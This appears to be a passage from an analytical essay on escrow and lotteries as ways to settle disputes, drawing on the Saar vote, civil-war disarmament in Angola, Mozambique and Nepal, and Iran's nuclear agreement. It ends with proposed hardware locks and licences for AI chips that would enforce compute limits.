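Two sides may disagree about the odds of a vote, unlike those of a coin toss, and this can make a deal easier to reach. In 1918 the French still thought that the Saarlanders would come to favour France once they had experienced its liberal government. Germany also expected to win, so both sides could accept a vote. The disagreement did not last. Wambaugh thought that before the Nazis took power at least 95 per cent would have chosen Germany, and van der Goes van Naters considers the result certain from 1920 onwards.

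By 1934 the vote was therefore more like a handover on a fixed date than a lottery. Spaniel and colleagues expect an impatient occupier to break such a promise when the date arrives. The promise held in the Saar, partly because France was not the occupier by then. It still owned the mines, but the commission governed the territory and the last French troops had left.

Only France had to accept a defeat, so the case does not show whether Germany would have accepted one. In 1934 French officials feared that Saarlanders whom the SS had secretly recruited would seize power. The Deutsche Front replied that seizing power would be foolish because it would risk a return to Germany that was already certain. A movement that expected to lose the vote would not have had that reason to wait.

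Germany also did not choose to hand over the Saar to a holder. It had lost a war and signed the treaty under protest, and several of the states that helped write the treaty were strong enough to enforce it. If the two strongest powers disputed a territory, no one could force either to hand it over, and no third state could send troops that either had to respect.

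## Armies: Angola, Mozambique and Nepal

A civil war that neither side can win leaves one country with two armies. Both sides want the government and only one can have it, so peace agreements often provide for an election. The election works like a lottery, because neither side knows the result when it signs. The League held the Saar in escrow until its vote, but here the sitting government, usually one of the two contenders, goes on running the country during the campaign. Mediators instead ask both sides to give up their armies, so that the loser cannot take back by force what it lost in the vote.

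States that make peace with each other keep their armies, but governments and rebels that settle a civil war have to merge or disband theirs, and neither can then punish the other for cheating. The political scientist Barbara Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, uses this difference to explain why only 20 per cent of the civil wars of 1940–1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, against 55 per cent of wars between states. The two sides can disarm in stages, but on any schedule a side eventually becomes unable to defend itself alone, and its rival only has to wait until then. Walter adds that a plan that is 95 per cent safe may look fine on paper but still be too dangerous for the people who have to disarm.

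Disarming at the same pace does not change either side's odds of winning a fight. Suppose each army has 100,000 soldiers and sends 80,000 home. Under the earlier rule that a side's chance of winning equals its share of total capability, the odds are still even. If one army sends 80,000 home and the other only 20,000, the slower one's chance of winning rises to 0.8. Joint disarmament helps because, after the vote, the winner gets the taxes, the police and the new national army, while the loser has to rebuild from very little.

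### Angola: a vote between two armies

Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA had fought since independence from Portugal in 1975. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed the government, while South Africa and the United States backed UNITA. On 31 May 1991 President José Eduardo dos Santos and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, signed the Bicesse Accords. Both sides agreed to gather their troops at about 46 assembly areas, form a single national army and a neutral police force, demobilise the remaining soldiers, and hold free elections in the autumn of 1992.

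The two sides were to monitor each other. According to a United Nations history of the mission, joint teams of government and UNITA members supervised the ceasefire, while up to 350 unarmed UN military observers checked the teams' work. The observers also counted troops and weapons in the assembly areas but could not have stopped either from leaving.

By October 1991 the assembly of troops was far behind schedule. On 27 September 1992, two days before voting began, the two armies formally dissolved and the joint army formally came into existence. By 7 October the government had demobilised 96,620 soldiers, 80 per cent of the planned number. UNITA had demobilised a much lower proportion.

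More than 91 per cent of the 4.8 million registered voters took part. Dos Santos won 49.57 per cent of the presidential vote and Savimbi 40.07 per cent. In the parliamentary election the governing party, the MPLA, beat UNITA by 53.74 per cent to 34.1. Because dos Santos had fallen just short of half, the law required a second round. Savimbi's chance of winning it was poor, because if the same people had voted again, he would have needed nearly all of the 10.4 per cent that had gone to other candidates.

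UNITA began alleging massive fraud on 3 October, before officials had announced the result. Within days eleven of its generals, including the commander of its army, walked out of the joint army. Investigators went to all eighteen provinces and found no conclusive evidence of fraud large enough to change the outcome. After the official announcement on 17 October, UNITA seized municipalities across the country, and on 31 October heavy fighting broke out in the capital. By January 1993 the UN Secretary-General considered Angola probably worse off than before the accords, and the fighting had forced the UN to evacuate 45 of its 67 posts. The war continued, with interruptions, until government troops killed Savimbi in 2002.

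The Secretary-General listed ineffective demobilisation and storage of weapons among the root causes. Angolans had plenty of warning about both, since the UN was counting the soldiers and smaller parties complained during the campaign that two armies still existed. But the UN observers were unarmed, and the government had already sent home nearly 100,000 of its own men. Unlike a coin toss on a public ledger, an election also has a count that the loser can dispute. Whether or not Savimbi believed his own claims of fraud, they gave his soldiers a reason to fight.

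### Mozambique: the armies go home first

Mozambique's government and the rebel movement Renamo signed their peace agreement in Rome on 4 October 1992, as Angola's was collapsing. The United Nations chaired the commission that supervised the agreement, whose members included both sides, Italy as mediator, and several other states. It also sent several thousand armed peacekeepers. The agreement called for elections within a year, but they took place only in October 1994, after most of the soldiers on both sides had left their units.

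The Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization*, part of a database of peace agreements, lists 49 assembly points in Mozambique, 29 for government troops and 20 for Renamo's. Demobilisation was slow here too. It was due to start on 1 March 1994 but began on 10 March, partly because Renamo had not delivered its list of names. But Renamo did not hold its men back as UNITA had. An April progress report by the United Nations (1994) found that 81 per cent of Renamo's soldiers were in the assembly points, compared with 55 per cent of the government's.

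The assembly points stopped admitting soldiers on 15 August, about ten weeks before the vote. By then the UN had registered 64,130 government soldiers and 18,227 from Renamo, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1995* (1995). The agreement provided for a joint army of 30,000. Human Rights Watch thought it might reach 12,000, because most soldiers on both sides wanted to leave. If so, about 70,000 of the 82,357 registered soldiers would become civilians.

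Each demobilised soldier could expect six months of payments from the government and another eighteen from foreign donors. Like the coal that France received for the Saar's mines, this money rewarded the losing side for accepting the result. But the donors owed it to individual soldiers, so a commander who wanted to go back to war would have had to persuade his men to risk it. Many of Renamo's men had already stopped obeying their commanders. They mutinied repeatedly during 1994, and on 1 June soldiers at the Mocubela assembly point badly beat one of their generals.

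Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, called a boycott on the eve of the election and dropped it under foreign pressure. He lost to President Joaquim Chissano and accepted the result, and Renamo became the main opposition party in parliament. It's hard to know how much of this was his choice, because by then he could hardly have put together an army like the one Savimbi had kept.

Most UN staff had gone by the end of November. Renamo still had some armed men, and in 2013 they and government forces began fighting again, mainly in the centre of the country. The two sides signed another peace agreement in 2019. Renamo's remaining forces could mount ambushes on the main roads but could not take the capital, so the result of 1994 stood despite the renewed violence.

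### Outside guarantors

The contrast between the two countries fits Walter's main finding. She studied the 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990 and met a standard definition, which included at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. In 17 of them the two sides negotiated seriously, and 8 of those produced a settlement that lasted at least five years. She chose five years to see whether a settlement would survive the first general election. She reports that negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the two sides were fighting about, and usually failed without such a power.

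Walter grades the guarantees by what the outside power put at risk. A weak guarantee is a leader's public promise to intervene if the settlement breaks down. A moderate one requires at least 500 soldiers in the country before the two sides start carrying out the agreement, and a strong one at least 10,000. Angola and Mozambique are not in her sample, but the UN's observers in Angola would have fallen short of a moderate guarantee, while its force in Mozambique would have had enough soldiers for one. UNITA also seems to have thought that troop numbers mattered, since it refused during the 1993 talks to start demobilising until 12,000 UN troops were in place.

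Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, extends the period to 1992 and again finds that civil wars seldom end by agreement without active outside intervention. Most of the wars are the same, so the book is more a fuller treatment than an independent test. Foreign governments may also prefer to send troops where they already expect peace to hold, which would make the troops look more effective than they are. Walter accepts that a guarantee cannot end a war that the two sides want to continue, and that very large forces make it hard to tell a settlement the parties reached from one that outsiders imposed.

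Such guarantors can also make poor holders. Walter argues that an outside power's promise is believable only if the power has interests of its own in the country, such as investments or strategic ties, and enough force to punish either side. Williamson's king would have avoided sending his daughter to a captor with that much interest in keeping her. Syria had both the interest and the force when it sent 30,000 soldiers to Lebanon in 1976. Walter counts the settlement as a success, but Syrian troops stayed until 2005.

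### Nepal: a container that its owner could open

Nepal's two armies came closest to putting their weapons in escrow, and they had no guarantor. Maoist rebels had fought the state for ten years when they signed a peace agreement with an alliance of political parties in November 2006. A second agreement, in December, covered the weapons. Maoist fighters moved into seven main camps and 21 smaller ones, and the UN sent a political mission, UNMIN, with monitors but no troops.

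The mission's head, Ian Martin (2007), described the storage in *Statement of Ian Martin, Special Representative of the United Nations Secretary-General*. At each main camp the Maoists put their weapons on shelves in shipping containers, with a full inventory. UNMIN supplied a single lock for each container, and the camp commander kept the key. UN monitors lived next to the containers, watched them round the clock and inspected them with a Maoist representative present. At the Chitwan camp, UNMIN had installed a camera, floodlights and an alarm connected to sirens, and it planned to do the same at the other six. The government had not yet put up all the fences planned around the storage areas.

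By 23 February 2007 the monitors had registered 3,428 weapons, including 2,403 rifles, 91 mortars (55 made locally), 61 machine guns and 233 home-made guns. The Maoists kept 524 to guard the camps and 49 to protect their leaders, which left 2,855 under lock. By April the total registered had risen to 3,475, according to the United Nations' *Report of the UN SG on the request of Nepal* (2007).

The Nepalese army locked up the same number of weapons as the Maoists. United We Blog's *Maoists Hand Over Keys of (Some, not All) Arms Containers to Nepal* (2011) gives the number as 2,855, stored at the army's Chhauni barracks in Kathmandu. The Himalayan Times' *UNMIN completes NA weapons registration* reported that the weapons were of similar types. An army commander kept the key, and the monitoring was the same as in the Maoist camps.

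The UN therefore had the lock and each depositor had its own key. Breakout time, the arms control term for how long a party needs to regain a capability it has given up, was a few minutes for these weapons. If a Maoist commander had decided to open a container, the monitors could have sounded the alarm and told the other side, but they could not have stopped him.

An alarm that warns the other side could still deter an attack, even if nobody confiscates any weapons. Suppose a surprise attack would succeed half the time and an attack on a prepared enemy only a quarter of the time. With the values used for the data centre, the loser abides only if its chance of winning a fight is at most one in four, so it would attack if it could surprise the enemy but abide if the alarm would warn them.

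But a warning only helps a side that can respond to it. The Nepalese army was much larger than the Maoist force and still had most of its weapons, so it could have acted on an alarm from the camps. The alarm at Chhauni helped the Maoists much less, because the army could have attacked them without touching its containers. Although both sides locked up the same number of weapons, the Maoists gave up much more of their strength. UNMIN partly made up for this by inspecting about 490 army installations as well as the camps, according to United We Blog's *Status of the United Nations Mission in Nepal* (2008), which reproduces a UN report.

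The army posed a real danger. The International Crisis Group's *Nepal* (2011) reports that days before the April 2008 election, Maoist activists abducted supporters of a rival party, including two soldiers on leave. Without telling the government, the army's chief, General Katawal, ordered preparations for a rescue and for special forces to surround or "destroy" the Maoist headquarters in Kathmandu. Politicians defused the crisis at UNMIN's urging. It also helped that senior officers of the two armies knew each other from the joint committee that oversaw the arms agreement.

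The election chose an assembly to write a new constitution. Other parties had expected the Maoists to come a distant third, but they won 220 of the 575 elected seats and became the largest party. Their leader, Prachanda, became prime minister in August 2008. Because the Maoists had won, the election didn't test whether they would accept defeat. A closer test came in May 2009, when Prachanda resigned after the president overruled his attempt to dismiss General Katawal. Maoist commanders still had the keys to the weapons containers when the party left office, but the containers stayed shut. The Maoists were still the largest party and could expect to govern again, so they had a lot to lose by fighting.

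### How the keys changed hands

An escrow agent needs a release condition, and the Nepalese agreements had no clear one. Politicians were to decide later how many Maoist fighters would join the national army and what would happen to the others. In June 2008 the parties promised to settle this within six months, but it took nearly four years.

UNMIN left in January 2011, and a committee of the main parties took over monitoring the camps and weapons. In May the Nepali Congress, the Maoists' main rival, demanded the keys in return for extending the assembly's term. The Maoists refused, and all their factions agreed that handing over the weapons so early would amount to surrender. On 1 September they gave the keys to the committee. Its chairman was the prime minister, by then the Maoist Baburam Bhattarai, so the party that had deposited the weapons also led the body that received the keys. Republica's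 *Keys handed over in six cantonments* reported that commanders at the seventh camp, in Kailali, kept theirs because they had received no formal order from the party.

In April 2012 the Nepalese army, one of the two depositors, took over the camps, the fighters and more than 3,000 weapons, and so ended up with both deposits. According to The Hindu, the Maoist leaders were eager for this by then because they were losing control of the camps. Fighters who wanted to leave with a cash payment had threatened commanders who told them to join the army. A Nepali Congress leader told the newspaper that the takeover had made the peace process irreversible.

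### What stayed outside the containers

Monitors could count the mortars, machine guns and rifles in the containers, but nobody could be sure that the Maoists had handed in all their weapons. The army had listed 3,430 weapons it said the Maoists had taken from the security forces, and the Maoists registered 3,428. Nepali Times suspected that they had handed in just enough to match the list and hidden their modern guns. It quoted Prachanda's explanation for the missing weapons: "Some were washed away by rivers, others were reduced to ashes." Martin said that UNMIN could not tell whether the count was complete, though some of the registered weapons, such as AK-47s, were of kinds the security forces did not stock.

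About nine fighters had registered for every gun. The Crisis Group notes that the Maoists had relied heavily on home-made bombs, knives and hatchets, which partly explains the ratio and makes hidden guns less likely. But it also means that much of their fighting ability had never depended on guns, and they could still make bombs from pressure cookers after their guns were locked in containers.

The Maoists also chose which people to send to the camps. Observers and army officers had estimated their regular force at between 5,000 and 10,000 at the height of the war, yet 32,250 people registered. Of these, 8,638 did not attend the UN's interviews, and the UN disqualified about 4,000 more as minors or late recruits, which left 19,602. Part-time militia members probably account for some of the increase. But in a video from early 2008, Prachanda told fighters that the party had raised the number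 from 8,000 to 19,000, and that this would help it capture the state.

Girija Prasad Koirala, the prime minister at the time, had informally agreed to the inflated numbers, according to the Crisis Group. He distrusted the royal army and wanted a counterweight to it, and he expected the Maoists to lose the election and the camps to empty. Senior commanders kept their party posts, and many experienced fighters joined the Maoists' youth league, about 7,000 by a retired general's estimate. An escrow holder that only counts the fighters it receives can't stop a party from keeping back the ones it values most.

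Weapons can be locked in a container, but commanders, training and loyalty cannot. In Angola, UNITA kept all three through sixteen months of peace, and its generals left the joint army together. In Mozambique and Nepal, loyalty weakened over time. Nepal's rifles stayed in storage for five years, but the army that had carried them did not hold together. More than 9,000 of its fighters first chose to join the national army, but only about 1,600 and 116 officers went forward to the selection tests, according to The Hindu's *‘One country two armies’ situation ends in Nepal*.

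As armies shrink during a long wait, the eventual winner becomes safer, because the loser will have fewer followers to call back. But each side also has a reason to fight early, before its own army falls apart. Savimbi still had an army when the votes came in, and Angola was at war again a month after the polls closed.

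## Nuclear material: Iran's uranium and centrifuges since 2015

As with Nepal's fighters, a nuclear programme's equipment can be put into storage but its people's skills can't. Governments have studied this division more closely in nuclear programmes because so much depends on it. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to give up part of its ability to make a nuclear weapon in return for the lifting of sanctions. It would part with most of its enriched uranium and put most of its enrichment centrifuges into storage. The deal, known as the JCPOA, was not a full escrow because nobody drew lots. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions.

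About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share by removing other uranium atoms. Iran does this with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. If the process lost none of the 7, about 190 of the original 1,000 atoms would remain at 3.67 per cent, a level used for power-station fuel. About 35 would remain at 20 per cent, 12 at 60 per cent, and 8 at the 90 per cent that suits a bomb. Most of the work therefore comes early. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) estimates that reaching 20 per cent takes about nine tenths of the effort needed to reach 90.

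### What Iran shipped, stored and kept

The 2015 nuclear agreement, reprinted in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), let Iran keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas for fifteen years and enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent. Iran had to dilute the rest or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. By January 2016 it had shipped more than 12 tonnes to Russia, the British foreign secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 2016). This was a sale, so Russia had no duty to return the uranium. Russia was also a safe recipient, because it already had a large nuclear arsenal and gained little from the extra fuel.

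Most of the centrifuges stayed in Iran. For ten years, Iran could keep enriching uranium with 5,060 of its oldest model, the IR-1, at its main plant, Natanz. Another 1,044 could remain at a second plant, Fordow, but without uranium. Iran moved the surplus to Hall B at Natanz, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored it continuously. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* lists about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 more advanced IR-2ms stored there. Iran could remove a machine only to replace a broken one, and electronic seals showed the inspectors whether anyone had opened them. But the hall belonged to Iran, and as in Nepal, the inspectors could only report violations.

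The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed all of this on 16 January 2016, and the sanctions relief began. It also confirmed that Iran had taken the core vessel out of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which might have produced plutonium for weapons, and filled the vessel's openings with concrete, a step that would be hard to reverse.

The inspectors could not be sure the store was complete. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Implementation Day Report*, the IAEA had not established how many centrifuges Iran had ever made, so it had to start from the inventory of parts Iran declared.

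Iran could not hand over its know-how. According to American assessments, it had run a nuclear weapons programme until 2003, and the people who worked on it kept what they had learned. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had the technical ability to build a bomb but had not decided to. The Arms Control Association writes that limits can lengthen the time a bomb would take but "cannot undo that knowledge". For this reason, *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) treats the capacity to build nuclear weapons as a spectrum that includes skills as well as equipment.

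The agreement let Iran continue centrifuge research. Its engineers could test small numbers of four newer models and design others on computers, including at universities. The Washington Institute had called this research perhaps the most important threat to the deal's safety margin, since the newest models might be ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1. At that rate, between 250 and 500 of them would do the work of all 5,060 permitted machines, and a plant that small would be much easier to hide.

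The agreement dealt with Iran's know-how by requiring monitoring of the things Iran would need to use it. The IAEA was to monitor Iran's uranium ore for 25 years and its centrifuge rotors for 20. A similar approach could apply to AI, since a developer that gives up a trained model still knows how to train another.

### A year to respond

Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which analysts usually take to be 25 kilograms. It depends on the amount of enriched uranium the country has, its level of enrichment, and the number and quality of centrifuges available. Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran's breakout time was estimated at two to three months. Iran had more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, nearly enough for a bomb if enriched further. JTA's *Moniz* (2015) reports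 the American energy secretary's claim that the 2015 agreement would extend breakout time to at least a year, for at least ten years. The one-year figure does not appear in the agreement, according to a press report reposted by Energy Bulletin, but it was central to the negotiations because it was meant to give the United States and its allies time to respond.

Whether a year was enough depends on a comparison. Let B be the breakout time, D the time others need to detect that Iran has started, and R the time they need to decide and act. The limits protect them only if

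D + R < B.

In the loser's formula, q is Iran's chance of finishing before anyone stops it. With inspectors at Natanz almost every day, D could be a matter of days at a known site, but it might be much longer at a secret one.

R is harder to estimate. The agreement's procedure for a serious breach allowed up to 35 days of talks among the parties, unless the deadlines were extended, and then 30 days at the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so any permanent member could restore them with its veto. This takes about 65 days, and sanctions need many more months to hurt. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, and two other former officials argued that even a year might not be enough. Their article, included in Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, describes how agencies and laboratories could spend months checking the evidence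 before anyone presented a case to the president.

The Crisis Group thought the difference between breakout times of 6, 12 and 24 months hardly mattered, because American forces in the Persian Gulf could launch air strikes within days. Both arguments can be right, since the critics had in mind a response that required persuading people first. A long breakout time is valuable to governments that want to try pressure before force. JINSA (2022), an American institute critical of the deal, warned that if the breakout time fell below two months, the United States and its partners might struggle to detect a dash for a bomb and stop it.

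A country with enough uranium still has to turn it into metal, build a device and fit it to a missile. Former American officials thought this might take Iran another year, and a 2020 Israeli assessment estimated two years for the whole process. These steps are easier to hide, so it is risky to count on detecting them.

### What followed the American withdrawal

In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the agreement and began to restore its sanctions.

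American critics objected that the deal's limits were temporary while Iran's gains would last. The limit on centrifuges was to end after ten years and the limit on uranium after fifteen, and JINSA argues that other concessions would let Iran rebuild and expand its programme quickly. Trump also objected that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. In terms of escrow, the holder would have returned the deposit to its owner on a fixed date, and the owner would have kept the payment too. The American promise was also limited from the start. The United States undertook not to restore the sanctions "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress", and the next president, Trump, opposed the deal.

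Iran argued that it had done what it promised. The IAEA had verified the steps, and in January 2019 the American director of national intelligence still assessed that Iran was about a year from having enough material for a bomb. The agreement also recorded Iran's warning that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments, in whole or in part. Iran waited a year while the remaining parties tried and failed to make up for the lost trade. In May 2019 it began to break the limits, telling the IAEA before each step and saying it would return to them if the others kept their word.

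In July 2019 Iran began enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent, and the IAEA verified that month that it was exceeding the agreed limits. By June 2020 Iran was enriching to 4.5 per cent and had 1,088 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 per cent, more than enough for one bomb if enriched further. It was using more than 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced machines. The number of IR-1s matches the 5,060 permitted at Natanz plus the 1,044 at Fordow, so Iran seems to have begun with machines that the deal had left in place. It also rebuilt test units at Natanz from stored advanced models. The Arms Control Association estimated breakout at three to six months that summer. JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020) estimated four months, and noted that an explosion at a centrifuge assembly plant in July had probably delayed Iran's expansion by at least a year without lengthening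 the breakout time, which depended on the uranium stock and the machines already running.

Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021. The Crisis Group reports that Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, later put Iran's breakout time at "just a few weeks or less". That was down from a year, and shorter than JINSA's estimate of two months.

In escrow terms, Iran's recovery of its centrifuges was a refund for a failed sale. The uranium was gone, but Iran could make more. The United States had deposited nothing, so it forfeited no money or territory when it unilaterally restored sanctions. The deal's procedure for punishing a breach worked against Iran alone, and Iran's only protection was the right to take back what it had given up.

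Negotiators tried to restore the agreement in 2021 and 2022. Iran International's *US Officials* reports that American officials had by then concluded that even a restored deal would leave Iran less than a year from having enough fuel for a bomb. If the same limits no longer gave the same delay, Iran must have gained something the limits could not reverse, most likely experience with advanced centrifuges. The lost warning time is a rough measure of that experience, though extra machines and parts may account for some of the loss.

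### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its duty to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material, citing failures since 2019. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the agency's latest report, gives the dates of these events and those that followed. The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began and left Iran by the end of June. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but UN sanctions also returned that month, after Britain, France and Germany had triggered the procedure for restoring them. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed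 another resolution on its programme.

The strikes supported the Crisis Group's estimate of R, because the bombers were ready within a day of the vote. The strikes did much worse on D. Before the attacks, the IAEA had calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched a little further. Since then, the agency has been unable to check how much survived or where it is. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), it has also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to lower levels.

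A second war began on 28 February 2026 with more American and Israeli strikes, and a ceasefire in April stopped most of the fighting. Inspectors visited the power station at Bushehr in September, but they have not returned to the bombed sites or seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. They had planned to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the first bombing started. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is.

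JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* reports an American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a complete weapon. As a measure of Iran's remaining capacity, that is long by the standards of 2022, though the estimate covers more than producing the fuel. Governments can use those months only if they notice when the work begins, and without inspectors they depend on spies and satellites. The bombing probably lengthened B, but it also made D unknown, and D + R may now be greater than it was when the centrifuges were intact.

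Iran and Western governments disagree over who has to move first to end the deadlock. At a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026). The agency had said that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its nuclear material in peaceful use, and uranium enriched to 60 per cent has no ordinary civilian purpose. Iran denies wanting a bomb, and a public American assessment from 2025 judged that it was not building one (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. Both rounds of bombing followed critical findings by the IAEA, and Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for the attacks.

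That complaint points to a weakness in any monitored deposit. The monitor knows where the stake is and can reveal its location to an attacker, even unintentionally. The agency's reports go to its member governments, two of which had bombed the sites, so Iran has a reason to hide its uranium whether or not it wants a weapon.

### Sending the uranium abroad again

Russia has offered to take Iran's enriched uranium, as it did under the 2015 arrangement. Life.ru's *Москва предложила забрать ядерное топливо Ирана, чтобы снять опасения США* reports that in April the Kremlin's spokesman said Washington had rejected the offer. On 9 November Russia's ambassador in Tehran said it was still open, according to RT's *Россия сохранила предложение вывезти высокообогащённый уран из Ирана* (2026). Two days later RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) quoted Mohsen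 Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, as saying that Iran would not remove "a single atom" and had told Moscow so. Russia has since offered to take some spent reactor fuel as well, but that would not remove the uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

Qatar and Pakistan, the mediators, have proposed that Iran enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent in exchange for lighter sanctions and some of its frozen assets. 1news.az's *Iran will keep enriched uranium on its territory* reports an Iranian diplomat's reply that Tehran was studying the plan seriously. He insisted that the uranium stay in Iran under IAEA supervision, and asked for guarantees that the United States would not abandon a deal again, as it did in 2018. Trump objects to leaving the uranium in Iran. On 12 November he suggested that the United States did not need a deal, and his secretary of state has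 argued that economic pressure makes major combat unnecessary. By 21 November the talks had stalled over the uranium, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). The two countries also disagree about shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and Qatar was still trying to restart negotiations on 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

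Both sides could trust a deposit only if the United States contributed something too. Russia could hold the uranium under a contract that required it to send back low-enriched fuel if sanctions returned, which would give Iran more than it could recover in 2018. A bank could hold some of Iran's frozen money and pay out part of it for each month in which inspectors confirmed the limits. A bank that does business in dollars might still obey Washington, so the choice of holder would matter as much for the money as for the uranium. Iran's main demand, safety from another attack, is harder to meet because the United States would keep its bombers under any agreement.

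## Computing power: AI chips that can be locked

The seals on Iran's stored centrifuges could show inspectors that someone had taken a machine, but they could not stop anyone from using it. American nuclear bombs in Europe have a stronger safeguard. The United States has kept bombs at air bases in allied countries since the 1950s, and the allies' own pilots train to drop them in a war. American soldiers guard the bombs, but a host government could overpower the guards. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for these weapons. Nobody can arm a locked bomb without the code, which the hosts do not have. A government that seized a bomb could not use it, though it might in time build a weapon from the nuclear material.

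With such a lock, a loser can keep the property at home but cannot run it, so nobody has to carry the stake away. AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, suit this method because a small computer beside each one could check the code. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a lock of this kind, called flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder of speculative technology, commissioned the work. The researchers reason that if AI becomes as dangerous as nuclear weapons, rival states will want a referee, but one they all trust would be extremely hard to find, so a device on the chip would do the job instead.

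### How the lock would work

Each AI chip, or group of chips, would sit in a sealed casing with its memory and a much smaller computer called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the casing would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read, encrypt or block them. The guarantee processor's design would be public so that any government could search it for hidden functions.

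The guarantee processor has a private key, a secret number that lets it produce signatures nobody else can forge. Thousands of chips usually share the work of training a large model. Each processor would attach a signed receipt to its chip's results, recording the calculations behind them, and the processors would add up the receipts as the results moved from chip to chip. The owner could then show a rival a signed statement that the model took less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. An owner that accounted for a data centre's whole capacity in this way could also prove that no forbidden training run had taken place there.

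Sensors in the casing, with a backup battery, would detect attempts to open it. The device would then erase the private key, so the chip could never again sign a believable claim. It could also destroy the chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. These parts would work separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

How strong the casing must be depends on the promise. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a casing that only reveals tampering is enough for checking how an owner has used its chips. A promise about future use needs a casing that disables the chip before anyone can get around the rules. The loser of a draw promises not to use its chips in future, so a draw needs the stronger casing.

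The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Depending on how the makers set it up, the chip's owner, one government, or a quorum of states could write these rules. With a quorum, an agreed number of states must all sign a change. An owner could also make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, placing its chips under a rule that it cannot withdraw for a fixed period. Other parties can check that the rule is in force.

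Switching a chip off from outside is hard because its owner controls the cables and can block any message telling it to stop. The solution is a chip that would run only while it had a valid licence, a signed permission with an expiry date. An authority could then stop the chip by not issuing the next licence. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable off-switch. Software updates could also expire, each after about three months, and the chip would then stop until its owner installed the next one. An owner could carry licences and updates by hand into a data centre with no internet connection.

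### A draw on locked chips

None of the flexHEG reports describes a draw, but licences and binding commitments are enough to build one. Suppose two states each have 50,000 AI chips and dispute which of them will go on to build the most powerful AI and which will stop.

1. Both states place their chips under the same binding commitment. From noon on an agreed day, a chip will run only if it has a licence from one particular device. The states lock their chips in turn, 5,000 at a time, so that neither risks much by going first.
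2. Experts from both sides inspect the device, a guarantee processor with a random number generator and its own signing key. If either state has not locked all its chips by that morning, the device issues licences to both and there is no draw.
3. The device picks a winner at the agreed odds. It signs one permanent licence, valid only for the winner's chips, and publishes it by several routes at once.
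4. The winner loads the licence and its chips keep running. The loser's chips reach noon without a licence and stop.

Petrie and colleagues suggest taking turns for commitments that each side will make only if the other does. Neither state gains by cutting the device off before the draw, because both sides' chips stop without a licence. Cleve's proof that two parties cannot toss a perfectly fair coin by exchanging messages does not apply, because a device that both have inspected tosses the coin. The draw is as reliable as that device and the 100,000 casings.

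As a holder, the device has an advantage over the commission that governed the Saar or the committee that received Nepal's keys, because it cannot use the chips itself. It can take the stake away from the loser but cannot deliver it to the winner, because the chips are still in the loser's buildings.

The result is less secure when the draw only switches off the loser's chips than when the winner takes them over. Suppose each state has 20 units of capability from chips and 30 from other sources. After the draw the winner has 50 units and the loser 30, so the loser's chance of winning a fight, q, is 0.375, compared with 0.3 when the winner took over a whole data centre. Both are above the earlier limit of 0.25, so the loser would fight in either case. For the loser to accept the result when its chips are only switched off, chips must make up at least two thirds of each side's capability.

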